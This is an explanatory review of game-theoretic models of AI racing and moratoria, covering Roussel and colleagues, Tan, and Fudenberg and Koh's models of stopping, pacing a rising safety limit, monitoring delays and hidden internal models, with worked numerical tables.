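C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the switching points are:

| Lead | Frontrunner, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival pauses | Frontrunner, even if rival races | Laggard, even if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

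These numbers produce the four "strategic worlds" on Roussel and colleagues' map. With a lead of 0.1 and a C of 2, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner responds by racing too. This world is called Preemption. The example with C at 3 lies in Trust, where the outcome depends on what each side expects. If C is 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. This is Safe Harmony, which can occur even if the laggard would race against a racing frontrunner. The fourth world, Subversion, appears at larger leads. With a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races for the chance to overtake it.

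The two players have different breaking points because racing helps a player only in contests it would otherwise have lost. At a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner would lose 27% of evenly run races and the laggard 73%, so the laggard can gain more by racing. In the formulas, C + 1 is proportional to a player's chance of losing an evenly run race. A very distant laggard has the highest breaking point, but its choice matters little because it would almost always lose anyway.

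### Turning costs into probabilities

The map's vertical axis shows how bad a disaster would be, not how likely. The 15% chance stays fixed throughout. To find the probabilities at which a player pauses even against a racing rival, hold the speed gained by racing constant and vary only the risk:

| Disaster is worse than a safe win is good by a factor of | Evenly matched players | Frontrunner with a lead of 0.1 | Laggard behind by 0.1 |
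|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 32% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% | 39% |
| 9 | 15% | 9% | 20% |
| 20 | 8% | 4% | 11% |

In Roussel and colleagues' own formula, a higher risk also brings more speed, because the safety given up equals the capability gained. Raising the risk from 15% to 30% therefore makes a unilateral pause harder to justify. For evenly matched players, the breaking point rises from C = 8.9 to C = 21.3.

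The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Those answers concern the danger of AI in general, but the model treats 15% as the danger that a moratorium would remove, and assumes that a side which pauses and then wins carries no risk. If that side still carried a 10% risk, compared with 15% for a racer, evenly matched players would need a C of 6.0 instead of 1.6 to pause together, and 28.6 instead of 8.9 to pause against a racing rival. The case for a self-interested moratorium therefore depends heavily on how much the pause would reduce the risk.

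More luck has the opposite effect. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the breaking point against a racing rival from 8.9 to 2.2 for evenly matched players, much as Emery-Xu and colleagues found. One side always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The model would need another outcome to include the chance that nobody could build it.

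In Roussel and colleagues' model, C matters even against a rival that is sure to race, because one player's caution changes the danger. A player that pauses still wins 18% of the time when the players are evenly matched, and there is no disaster when it wins. In Tan's comparison, D cancels even against a rival that is sure to deploy, but this requires that waiting change neither whether the rival deploys nor how safely it does so.

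The two papers therefore differ on how a frightening accident would affect the race. Tan argues that a limited disaster would slow it only if governments changed the payoffs in response, and would speed it up if each side thought itself the safer one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.1, an accident that raised the perceived C from 2 to 3 would allow trust to prevent a race that was otherwise certain. As evidence that fear is growing, they cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed the same year. Both show concern more than willingness to stop, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

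### How bad it is to lose

A player's breaking points in Roussel and colleagues' model depend on W and C only through

W/(1 + C).

Whether a player pauses depends partly on how bad losing is, measured on a scale from a safe win to disaster. The 2013 model calls this quantity enmity. Evenly matched players can hold a mutual pause if losing is less than 39% as bad as disaster, but each pauses against a racing rival only if losing is less than 10% as bad. These thresholds are 72% and 19% for a frontrunner with a lead of 0.1, and 26% and 7% for the laggard. A government that sees defeat as nearly as bad as extinction will race in all of these cases.

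But the fear of losing has this effect partly because of what "pause" means in the model. Even in a mutual pause, one side builds superintelligence safely and the other side loses. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption about their baseline pace. If a pause instead means nobody builds it, the fear of losing affects restraint differently.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, examines that case. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. Building it alone brings a win or a disaster, and a mutual pause is stable when that gamble is worth less than 0. If disaster is d times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster has to exceed

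1/(1 + d).

That is 50% if they are equal, 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The cost of losing is left out because a side that breaks a mutual pause is not escaping defeat. One commenter objected to assuming a high d for individual leaders, who might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make winning so valuable also make racing so dangerous. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026), a policy version of Tan's argument, argues that states would race because they see certain defeat and lost sovereignty as worse than a probable catastrophe. But in Tan's equations, a country that loses to a safe AGI gets 0, the same as if nobody had built one. Adding a penalty of 10 for losing lowers the preemption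 threshold in the base case from 12.5 to 2.5 and leaves the survival threshold unchanged. The region grows, but a country inside it still does best by waiting if its rival will wait.

The more a side fears losing, the less it has to doubt its rival before it abandons a pause. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. Under the essay's payoffs, if losing is as bad as winning is good, each side has a reason to keep pausing until it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is as bad as disaster, each side has a reason to race once it thinks that likelihood is just over 20%.

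## Racing toward an unknown threshold when stopping is final

A side that doubts its rival would have less to guess if it could see the rival stop before deciding what to do itself. Most of the AI race models so far don't allow this, because both sides choose only once, but Fudenberg and Koh build their model around it. They start from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh work out how far two such firms would go without an agreement.

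Both firms start level and advance at the same constant speed, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent in the race. Its only decision is when to stop. A firm that has stopped keeps earning, but its profits shrink if the other firm pulls ahead. The risk of disaster comes only from the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's technology, and ends once both firms have stopped. A disaster wipes out both firms' profits.

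Stopping is also final. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh argue that a firm may find it too expensive to rebuild the teams, infrastructure and organisation it would need to restart. This argument fits a firm that closes a research programme better than one that delays a training run by three months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals with reversible pauses.

### A floor and a ceiling

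Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped follows the same rule as a party acting alone, and continues while the proportional gain from going further exceeds the hazard. But that gain depends on how far along the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh assume it is at least as large when the rival is further along, because the firm then has more customers to win back or defend.

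This gives two benchmarks, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting line. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would go no further. That is the most optimistic belief a firm in a close race can hold, because it implies that any further step would put the firm ahead. In every equilibrium, the frontier ends up between the floor and the ceiling.

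The frontier reaches at least the floor because the last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the starting line, so its gain from continuing is at least the gain that defines the floor. The two firms would not stop at the same moment before the floor, because either would do better to wait an instant, see the other stop, and continue alone.

### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

The argument for the ceiling uses backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back. If the race has reached the ceiling and one firm has already stopped, the other faces a stationary rival. At the ceiling, the gain from advancing against such a rival no longer exceeds the hazard, so the remaining firm stops too.

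If both firms are still active at the ceiling, both stop. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see that it is now the only active firm and stop too, for the reason just given. Stopping therefore ends the danger with the two firms level. If a firm goes on, the best it can hope for is that its rival stands still and lets it take the lead, and even that isn't worth the extra danger. If the rival goes on as well, the firm faces the extra danger without gaining the lead.

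Each firm needs only to see whether the other has stopped and to know that the other is rational, so neither needs a treaty or the other's goodwill. The argument also works for more than two firms. With three, the first to stop leaves the other two in the position described above.

The same reasoning does not make the firms stop much earlier, although both would gain if it did. Before the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to continue. A firm that stopped early would therefore lose customers to its advancing rival, and it could not threaten to resume. One firm's stop leads the other to stop immediately only once the race has reached the ceiling.

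### A contest for market share

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the two benchmarks with the contest for shares of a prize from the opening section. Take the unit of time as a year, let β be 0.3, and call γ, the sensitivity of market share to a lead, the contest weight. The hazard is

0.2 × exp(0.4t),

so it starts at 20% a year and rises. With a contest weight of 1, the gain for two level firms, β + γ/2, is 0.8, and the hazard reaches 0.8 at

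t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.47.

This is the ceiling. The floor is about 1.91, where the hazard equals the gain for a firm whose rival is stuck at the start. That gain is β + γ/(exp(γt) + 1), which falls as the firm takes more of the market.

The cumulative hazard by time t is 0.5 × (exp(0.4t) − 1). At the ceiling it is 1.5, so the chance of having crossed the danger threshold is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. At the floor the chance is 44%. The chance reaches 50% at t = 2.17, which can serve as the best estimate of the threshold.

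| Contest weight | Floor | Risk at the floor | Ceiling | Risk at the ceiling | Buffer at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 22% | 1.01 | 22% | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 45% | 2.53 | 58% | none |
| 1 | 1.91 | 44% | 3.47 | 78% | none |
| 2 | 1.60 | 36% | 4.68 | 94% | none |

With a contest weight of 0, a lead wins no customers, so the floor and the ceiling are equal. The ceiling passes the best estimate of the threshold once the weight exceeds about 0.35. The floor falls again at high weights because a firm far ahead of a stuck rival soon has few customers left to win.

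At a contest weight of 1, competition raises the risk even at the floor, from 22% to 44%. The firm at the floor has 87% of the market and is still taking customers from its rival, which adds 0.13 to its gain. A company that owned the whole market from the beginning would gain only the 0.3 from its own progress and would stop at 1.01. Fudenberg and Koh's description of the floor as the point where a monopolist would stop is therefore slightly misleading.

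### Where between the two they stop

The July version of the paper does not determine where the firms will stop within the wide range from 1.91 to 3.47. In the August version, Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium if stopping first is worth more at the ceiling than at any earlier date. The next table checks this condition for a contest weight of 1 and a discount rate of 10%, with payoffs in multiples of the prize's starting value per year.

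| First firm stops at | Second firm continues to | First firm expects | Second firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.04 | 8.46 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.87 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.37 | 4.19 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The first firm's payoff rises all the way to the ceiling, so the firms pass the test and both stop at 3.47. Stopping earlier would reduce the danger, but most of the benefit would go to the rival.

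Each firm can expect 3.64 from this race. If both had stopped at 1.01, each could have expected 5.27. If neither had started, each would have had 5.00 with no risk. Two rational firms that see each other's every move therefore end up worse off than if they had never started, and they run a 78% risk of disaster.

In a steeper contest, the firms may stop at different times. Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens once the contest weight exceeds about 1.8, in an equilibrium where one firm has the role of stopping first. If that firm stops a little sooner, its rival does too, and in a steep contest this benefit outweighs the lost market share. At a weight of 2, the first firm stops at about 3.9 and the second at about 4.2, both below the ceiling of 4.68, but the chance of disaster is still close to 90%.

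Rivalry does less damage where customers are slower to follow the leader. In another example, two firms sell the same good and use new technology to cut their costs, with a constant hazard of 50% a year. The floor is at 0.51, with a risk of 23%, and the ceiling is at 0.59, with a risk of 25%. But a single owner would not develop the technology, because even the first step would only just match the hazard. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from having a rival, although the gap between the floor and the ceiling makes the effect of rivalry look tiny.

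### A stopping point without a buffer

Pessimists about AI races think fear of disaster cannot hold back a firm that expects its rivals to continue. In September 2026, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gave the industry's competing incentives as a reason a slowdown could be unlikely. The firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fit the pessimists' view, since they may race even at an expected loss.

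The existence of a ceiling counters this view. A firm has no reason to stop if its rival will go on regardless, but the rival's choice depends on the danger and on what it sees. Below the ceiling the pessimists are right, because one firm's stopping would not persuade the other to stop. Once the hazard exceeds what a firm could gain even against a rival that had stopped, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both will stop, though further out than they would without a rival.

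The ceiling offers only limited reassurance. In the example, it lies well beyond the best estimate of the threshold, so the firms have no buffer when they reach it, and most such races end in disaster before then. With a contest weight of 10, the ceiling would be about 8.2, and the chance of reaching it safely would be about 3 in a million.

The reply also requires the hazard to overtake the gain eventually. If the hazard stayed at 20% a year and the gain at 80%, there would be no ceiling, and the firms would continue until disaster struck. Firms that believed the hazard was constant could not tell from their own progress when to stop.

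Profits in this model also grow smoothly, with no finishing line. In Tan's model, countries compete for a technology that one of them can deploy suddenly to take most of the prize. Near such a finishing line, one more step could bring an enormous gain even against a rival standing still, which would move the ceiling out. This difference in prizes is part of why the two models lead to different conclusions.

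### When news of a stop arrives late

A rival's decision to stop training more powerful systems is harder to see than a product launch. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. During that delay, the rival of a firm that has stopped keeps advancing, takes its customers and prolongs the danger.

Their example describes a race that has already reached the ceiling. A firm's own progress raises its profits by g = 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by d = 25% a year, the hazard is h = 100% a year, and the discount rate is r = 10%. A hazard that high means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Because h exceeds g, a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop immediately. (The numbers break one of the model's stated conditions, that r exceed g − d, but the results do not appear to depend on it as long as h exceeds g.)

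With a current profit of 1 a year, each firm would get 10 if both stopped together and 1.18 if both raced until disaster struck. The table shows what a firm could expect in other cases. The last column is for a firm that doesn't yet know its rival has just stopped, and that will stop as soon as it finds out.

| Average delay in the news | Stopping first | Stopping once it sees the rival's stop |
|---|---|---|
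| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 4 years | 2.19 | 4.12 |
| 2 years | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 6 months | 6.27 | 8.08 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

If the news takes 20 years on average, stopping first is worth less than racing until disaster. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, though not the only one, and no firm can improve its position by giving up alone. The dividing line is an average delay of

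(h − g + d)/(rg),

which is 15 years in this example. A higher hazard makes the line longer, so firms can tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous. Impatience makes it shorter. With a discount rate of 100% instead of 10%, delays of more than 18 months would be enough to make an endless race self-enforcing.

In this example, delays of months therefore lead reasonably patient firms into what economists call a war of attrition, which is a milder problem than an endless race. In every row of the table, the firm that stops second gets more, so each firm has a reason to wait for the other. With an average delay of a month, stopping second is worth about 0.5 more than stopping first, but each further month in which both carry on lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so neither has much reason to hold out for long.

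Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay. This guarantee is weak for the numbers above. It applies only when the average delay is below about 20 days, and at one week it still allows an expected overshoot of up to five months, or a chance of disaster of up to about one in three. At one day, the limit on the expected overshoot is about two weeks. These limits hold for every equilibrium, and the actual overshoot may be much smaller.

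In this model, a firm cannot announce a stop while secretly carrying on, and a firm that learns of a rival's stop knows that it is permanent. Companies that watched each other through press statements and job advertisements would have much less reliable information.

### Three zones of trust

The argument for the ceiling also assumes that both firms are rational and that each knows the other is. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm need not be crazy to behave this way. It would do the same if it sincerely believed the danger was small, or if its investors would never let it stop.

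Stopping beside such a rival is costly. In the example, the firm that stops can expect 0.74, compared with 1.18 if it had gone on racing, so it loses 0.44. Let p be the chance that the rival is rational, W the last column of the table above and S the middle column. If both firms have a common date on which rational firms stop, a firm prefers to stop on that date instead of waiting for proof when

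p(10 − W) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

Without a common date, someone has to go first. If its rival will otherwise continue, a firm prefers to go first when

p(S − 1.18) ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

| Average delay in the news | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |
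| None | impossible | 4.7% |

When trust is below both figures in a row, every equilibrium is a race to ruin in which no firm ever stops, even if every firm is rational. When trust is high enough for stopping together but too low for stopping first, the outcome depends on what the firms expect. They may all stop at once, or race forever because no firm will stop first.

When trust is high enough for a firm to stop first, endless racing between two rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium. Its probability is at most r², where r is the odds needed to stop first divided by the actual odds, and a trust level p has odds p/(1 − p). If each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, and news takes a month to arrive, this limit is 0.3%. When trust is barely high enough, the limit is close to 100% and rules out very little.

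### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

In the trust table, faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because each firm is tempted to continue past the agreed date until it can confirm that the other has stopped. At a hazard of 100% a year, this is very dangerous when checking takes four years. When checking takes a month, a firm loses little by doing it, but if both firms wait to see the other stop, neither will.

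If two firms each give the other a one-in-twelve chance of being rational, they can stop together when the average delay is four years. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, neither trusts the other enough to stop together or to stop first, so they race to ruin in every equilibrium. The damaging range is a delay of about seven to 27 months. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, but the guarantee still allows a probability of up to 89% that two rational firms race forever, and up to 37% at one month.

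An inspection scheme that is only moderately fast could thus be worse than a slower one. To avoid this, a government could shorten the delay to well below the damaging range, or make it harder for a firm to keep going while it waits for proof. A firm that already trusts its rival a good deal does not face this problem. At a trust level of 50%, going first is worthwhile for every delay in the table.

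The surprisingly low trust levels in the table describe only what makes a rational firm willing to stop, and the overall danger can still be high. If each firm has a one-in-twelve chance of being rational, both are rational in fewer than 1% of cases. In all other cases, at least one firm never stops and disaster is certain. Even if the chance is 50%, three pairs in four include a firm that never stops. Monitoring's effect on trust matters most when both firms are rational but underestimate the chance that the other is.

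### If stopping does not end the danger

In the main model, the hazard disappears when the last firm stops. Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if it persists at the highest level reached, as it might if thieves or terrorists could misuse an existing system for as long as it existed. A firm that stops then avoids only the increase in hazard that further progress would bring. Two level firms have reached the new ceiling when the gain is no greater than

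(growth in the hazard)/(r + hazard).

A high hazard does not restrain firms if it has stopped growing. A uniformly higher hazard even prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

In the market-share example with a contest weight of 1, the change removes the ceiling. The hazard grows by 40% a year, so the expression above cannot exceed 0.4, while the gain for two level firms is 0.8. With a contest weight of 0, the gain is 0.3 and the ceiling stays at 1.01. Fear of disaster can therefore still stop firms that share the market evenly, but it no longer guarantees that close competitors will stop.

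The ceiling also moves if the hazard depends on how many firms are still active. When one firm stops, the race becomes safer for the other, which then has more reason to continue. An online appendix to the paper shows that the ceiling in this case depends on the hazard a single active firm creates. Suppose each firm contributes half of the hazard in the market-share example. The danger while both are active is the same as before, but the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 5.20, and the chance of disaster by the time they reach it rises from 78% to 97%.

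## Keeping pace with a safety limit that rises over time

AI companies that talk about slowing down usually mean holding back until safety work catches up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let two firms pause and resume as often as they like in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed *Racing to Ruin* in September 2026.

In this model, the danger threshold is a safety limit that rises over time. The limit is the highest capability that existing safety knowledge can handle without risk. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1, while each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. There is no hazard while the frontier is at or below the limit. Once the frontier passes the limit, the hazard depends on the gap between them and never falls as the gap grows. Waiting can therefore make a dangerous level of capability safe, which never happens when the threshold is fixed. Both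 firms know exactly where the limit is, so they can go right up to it and need no safety buffer.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits in proportion to

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits by α per unit of capability and lowers its rival's by β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β.

### Racing and pacing

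A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm follows a rule that depends on where the two firms and the limit are:

| Position | What a pacing firm does |
|---|---|
| Behind its rival | Goes at full speed until it draws level |
| Level, below the limit | Goes at full speed up to the limit |
| Level, at the limit | Advances at speed g, along with the limit |
| Level, slightly above the limit | Pauses until the limit catches up |
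| Level, far above the limit | Races for good |
| Ahead of its rival | Races to a distance above the limit of its own choosing, then pauses until the limit or the rival catches up |

The leader's chosen distance can be zero, so that it holds back at once, or infinite, so that it never does. If the limit reaches the leader before the rival does, the leader moves with the limit until the rival draws level. A leader that keeps pace with the limit therefore gives up its whole lead. The rival goes at full speed even when both firms are cooperating, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the frontier. If the rival were slower, the leader would have to wait longer for cooperation to begin and would be less willing to wait at all.

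### The two cutoffs

Suppose the firms are level at the limit, and the hazard takes a constant value λ whenever the frontier is above it. With a discount rate of r, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1/(r − growth). If both firms pace, there is no hazard, and each can expect

1/[r − g(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so each can expect

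1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, a plan to pace forever fails. Either firm could race instead and guarantee itself at least the racing value, because its rival can never go faster than full speed.

The upper cutoff comes from a leader at the limit whose rival will race whatever happens. While the leader is still ahead, its profits grow at α − β if it races and at gα − β if it paces. Racing adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its profits and λ to the hazard, so racing is the better choice as long as

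λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

The rival's effect on profits, β, has dropped out because the rival races in both cases.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A discount rate of 3 gives these values for each unit of current profit:

| Hazard above the limit | Both pace | Both race | A distant leader paces alone | Which rules can be equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing only |
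| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

The unit of time is arbitrary, and the durations below assume it is ten years. On that scale, the three hazards are 3%, 7% and 12% a year, the discount rate is 30% a year, and a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20% a year to its profits.

Even at the lowest hazard, 3% a year, two racing firms have a 26% chance of disaster in the first ten years and are certain to have one eventually. Pacing would have avoided it entirely. The firms race because the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. If they also had to bear harm to outsiders equal to their own loss, they would act as if the hazard were twice as high. A hazard of 0.3 would then count as 0.6, and pacing would become possible.

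At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would rather pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to race. This middle range exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Its width is (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows from full speed to the speed of the limit. If the rival's progress did more damage, with a β of 1.5, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.25 and pacing would be possible even at a hazard of 0.3. Fiercer rivalry of this kind makes a mutual slowdown more valuable, as long as it doesn't also raise the reward for a firm's own progress. In the market-share contest of *Racing to Ruin*, fiercer rivalry raises both that reward and the damage from a rival's progress.

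The result at 1.2 depends on Fudenberg and Koh's requirement that each firm's rule be the best choice from every position, including positions the race may never reach. Racing fails this requirement because a firm that was ahead would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival committed to racing. But a firm exactly level with such a rival gains nothing by slowing down, since the rival would then set the frontier.

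Fernández Domingos and Han's race game has the same three ranges of maximum risk for players who stick to one move throughout, with cutoffs at about 52% and 92%. People may have played much the same way at 60% and 90% because both are in the middle range.

### One slowdown with two possible endings

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard that is zero at the limit and rises by about 6.4 for each unit above it. To compare it with the cutoffs, they convert it into an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant hazard that would give racing firms the same expected profits.

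The leader starts at the limit, at a capability of 0.20, with its rival at 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of the limit while the rival continues at full speed, so the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, or two years. Until then, the leader's profits are flat, because the gain from its own progress exactly offsets the damage from its rival's. If V is what each firm can expect once they are level, the slowdown is worth

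(1 − exp(−0.6))/3 + exp(−0.6) × V.

If the leader slowed down against a rival that always races, it would have two years without risk but lose its lead, and it would go back to racing once the two were level. V would then be 0.3448, and the slowdown would be worth 0.3396. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader does not slow down.

If the rival will pace once it has caught up, V is 0.4 and the same slowdown is worth 0.370. In both cases the rival goes at full speed for the first two years, until it draws level, so the leader can't tell from watching it which kind of rival it faces.

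Even a leader that is unsure of its rival does better by slowing down, by these figures, if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will reciprocate. The threshold is this low because a leader that misjudges its rival can speed up again, having lost only 1.5% of what it could have expected. In the example of irreversible stopping, a firm that stopped lost 37% if its rival never would.

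### Starting too far above the limit

If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are far enough above the safety limit, they do better to keep racing than to wait for the limit to rise to their level, even though they know that racing on will end in disaster. While they wait, their profits don't grow and the danger continues.

Level firms facing a constant hazard of 0.7 will wait at most about 0.07 units of time, or eight months, for safety knowledge to catch up. If it is further behind than that, both firms race forever. A hazard of 1.2 raises the longest wait to about 22 months. So even in the range marked "pacing only", pacing depends on where the firms start. If an industry delays an agreement until its systems are several years ahead of safety knowledge, its members may no longer want one.

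A large lead can have the same effect. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader at the limit will pace only if its rival is less than about a year behind at full speed. With a longer lead, it would have to hold back for years before mutual pacing began, so it races instead. In the 2013 model the leader could use its lead to take precautions, but here it has to give up its lead to get the other firm to cooperate. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the limit paces no matter how large its lead is.

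A leader that is already above the limit weighs each possible stopping distance d against racing forever. From a distance D, what it can expect is

R(D) + max S(d) × [C(d) − R(d)],

where R is the value of racing forever, C(d) is the value of pausing at d and then pacing, and S(d) adjusts for the time and danger involved in getting from D to d. If the bracket is negative at every distance, the leader races forever.

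With a constant hazard, a leader that is going to pause does so immediately, because racing further would only prolong the danger. With a rising hazard, it may race further first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where g is 0.9, the leader goes further above the limit and then pauses. Its rival catches up before the limit does, and both firms wait until the limit reaches them, then keep pace with it. A firm that speeds up while above the limit could therefore still cooperate later.

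### Faster safety research and more patience

A higher g makes pacing more attractive, because firms that keep to the limit can move nearly as fast as firms that race. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.7 moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing survives. If g falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and only racing survives at the same hazard. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which could encourage firms to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect is weaker than the added incentive to pace if each further step above the limit adds no more to the hazard than the step before.

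Pacing depends on how fast safety advances relative to capability. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. Suppose this doubles the firms' top speed while the limit still rises at 0.5. The cutoffs become 1.5 and 3, so racing is the only outcome even at a hazard of 1.2. If safety research also doubles its speed, the cutoffs are 1 and 2, still twice their original values, because racing now gains a firm twice as much each year while the yearly hazard at any given distance is unchanged. AI that speeds up all research equally would therefore make pacing harder to sustain.

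Patience helps only if the hazard grows as the firms move further above the limit. If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. With the rising hazard from the slowdown example, the effective hazard is 0.90 at a discount rate of 30% a year. At 20% it is 1.12, above the upper cutoff, and at 80% it is 0.41, below the lower one. The hazard at each distance above the limit is the same in all three cases, but a patient firm gives more weight to the later years, when a race would have taken it far above the limit.

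### What threats can add

So far, each firm's speed has depended only on the current positions, but firms can also respond to what their rivals did in the past. The simplest threat is for both to pace until one breaks the arrangement, and then to race forever. Racing forever is a credible response as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this case, the threat can sustain permanent pacing only where pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is also the condition for pacing without the threat. Punishment doesn't lower the cutoff, because the prospect of a race doesn't deter a firm that prefers racing.

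If firms are patient enough, with r + λ below α, both can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. At a hazard of 0.7, this requires a discount rate of less than 13% a year. Taking turns can be worse for everyone else, because some of the development takes place above the limit and risks disaster. Firms that learn to cooperate may therefore agree to a more dangerous arrangement than simple pacing.

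Because so many arrangements are possible, Fudenberg and Koh also look for bounds that hold in every equilibrium. They begin with what a firm can guarantee itself. A firm tied with its rival at the safety limit can get at least the racing value by racing. If it instead pauses briefly at an earlier tie, its rival may end up ahead. The rival can then wait for the limit, keep to it for a while and start racing later, so it will not accept a lower payoff than this would give it. Since a disaster would end both firms' profits, whatever the rival does to protect itself also protects the firm that paused.

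This gives the firm that paused a guarantee of its own, which may be better than the racing value. Starting again from the better guarantee with the firms' roles swapped can raise it further, and repeating this brings it closer to a final level. An outcome so dangerous that the firms would get less than this level can't be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, provided r > α and g > 1/2.

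That upper limit can be useless in practice. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and any constant hazard below 6, which is 60% a year, the pause never improves on the racing value, so the limit on the chance of disaster equals the chance that two racing firms would face. The argument restricts what firms can do only when the danger is extreme or their profits respond differently to progress.

### Models that rivals cannot see

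Pacing depends on each firm seeing how far the other has advanced, but companies may use their most advanced models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each model stays hidden for a fixed time L. The firm then deploys it, and it begins to affect profits and the hazard.

During that time, a firm can break an agreement to pace without anyone noticing. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can respond by racing, but at the same top speed it will never close the gap. For a constant hazard, secretly racing is worth

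(1 − exp(−kL))/k + exp(−kL)/[k + β(1 − g)],

where k = r − α + βg + λ. The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing survives as long as this is no more than the pacing value of 1/[r − g(α − β)]. In the running example, the longest lag that allows pacing is:

| Hazard above the limit | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
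| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 42 months |
| 0.9 | 73 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, the extra profit from cheating isn't worth the danger, even if no one ever discovers it. The lags look long because the example assumes a slow industry, where full-speed progress adds 20% a year to a firm's profits. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, a 24-month lag would become ten weeks.

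There is little public evidence on the real lag. *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton's November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a published chart to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. The estimated gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. Converting that to months would also require knowing how fast the index was rising.

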